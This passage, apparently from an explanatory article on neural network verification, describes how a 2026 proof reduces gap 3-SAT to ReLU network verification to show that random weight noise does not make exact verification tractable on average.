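The verifier reached an answer in 95% of the 60,000 cases. However, the networks trained for larger changes are much less accurate. Those trained for changes of 8/255 misclassify more than 40% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with less than 5% for networks trained only for accuracy. Verification also still takes a lot of computing time. The 2,994 cases that timed out used more than 800 hours.

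### Random noise does not remove the hardness

The simplex method for linear programming runs much faster in practice than its exponential worst case suggests. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this in 2004 with smoothed analysis. They considered the hardest problem an adversary could choose, made small random changes to all of its numbers, and showed that the simplex method's average running time after these changes is polynomial. The hard cases depend on exact relationships between the numbers, which the random changes break.

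*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that no sound and complete verifier can guarantee polynomial average time on networks with a little random noise added to their weights, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. If hard networks depended on similar coincidences, this noise would make them easy to verify. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer, weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005.

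The proof starts from 3-SAT, like the earlier proofs of NP-hardness. A new network represents each clause with four ReLUs:

- Three nodes compute ReLU(ℓ − ½), one for each literal, where ℓ is 1 if the literal is true and 0 if it is false. Each result counts ⅔ towards the output.
- The fourth computes ReLU(L − ⅓), where L is the average of the three literals. The network subtracts this result.

A clause contributes ⅓ to the output if it has one true literal (⅔ × ½), two (⅔ − ⅓) or three (1 − ⅔), and nothing if it is false. Soltanalian proves that inputs between 0 and 1 can't produce a larger output than true-or-false inputs, so the largest output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together.

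With an ordinary 3-SAT formula, noise in thousands of weights could easily hide whether any assignment satisfies every clause. If the formula has 960 clauses, the largest output is 320 when an assignment satisfies all of them, and about 319.67 when the best assignment misses one. Soltanalian therefore uses a theorem by Johan Håstad, which shows that 3-SAT remains NP-hard even with a promise that either some assignment satisfies every clause or none satisfies more than 90% of them. The largest output is then either 320 or at most 288.

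The verifier has to decide whether the output can exceed 304, halfway between these values. The noise would have to shift the output by at least 16 to change the answer, but the proof shows that the average shift is at most about 8.6. Shifts much larger than the average are extremely unlikely, and for 960 clauses the probability of a changed answer is at most e⁻¹²⁰. The gap and the bound on the average shift both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the average shift remains too small to change the answer as clauses are added.

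A verifier that was fast on noisy networks would therefore also solve this version of 3-SAT quickly, with only a small chance of error. We could translate the formula into a network, add the noise, run the verifier and read off the answer.

This differs from the earlier problem of verifying a network with uncertain weights. As Wurm points out, the noise in Soltanalian's model changes the weights once, before verification begins. The verifier then knows the new weights and doesn't have to consider every possible error in them.

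Soltanalian's theorem is about networks that an adversary designed before noise was added to the weights. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, or that noise can never help a particular tool. The theorem does show that randomness in the weights can't by itself explain why many practical networks are easier to verify than the worst case. A small number of unstable nodes could still explain it, but that number depends on how developers trained the network and how large a range of inputs the specification covers.
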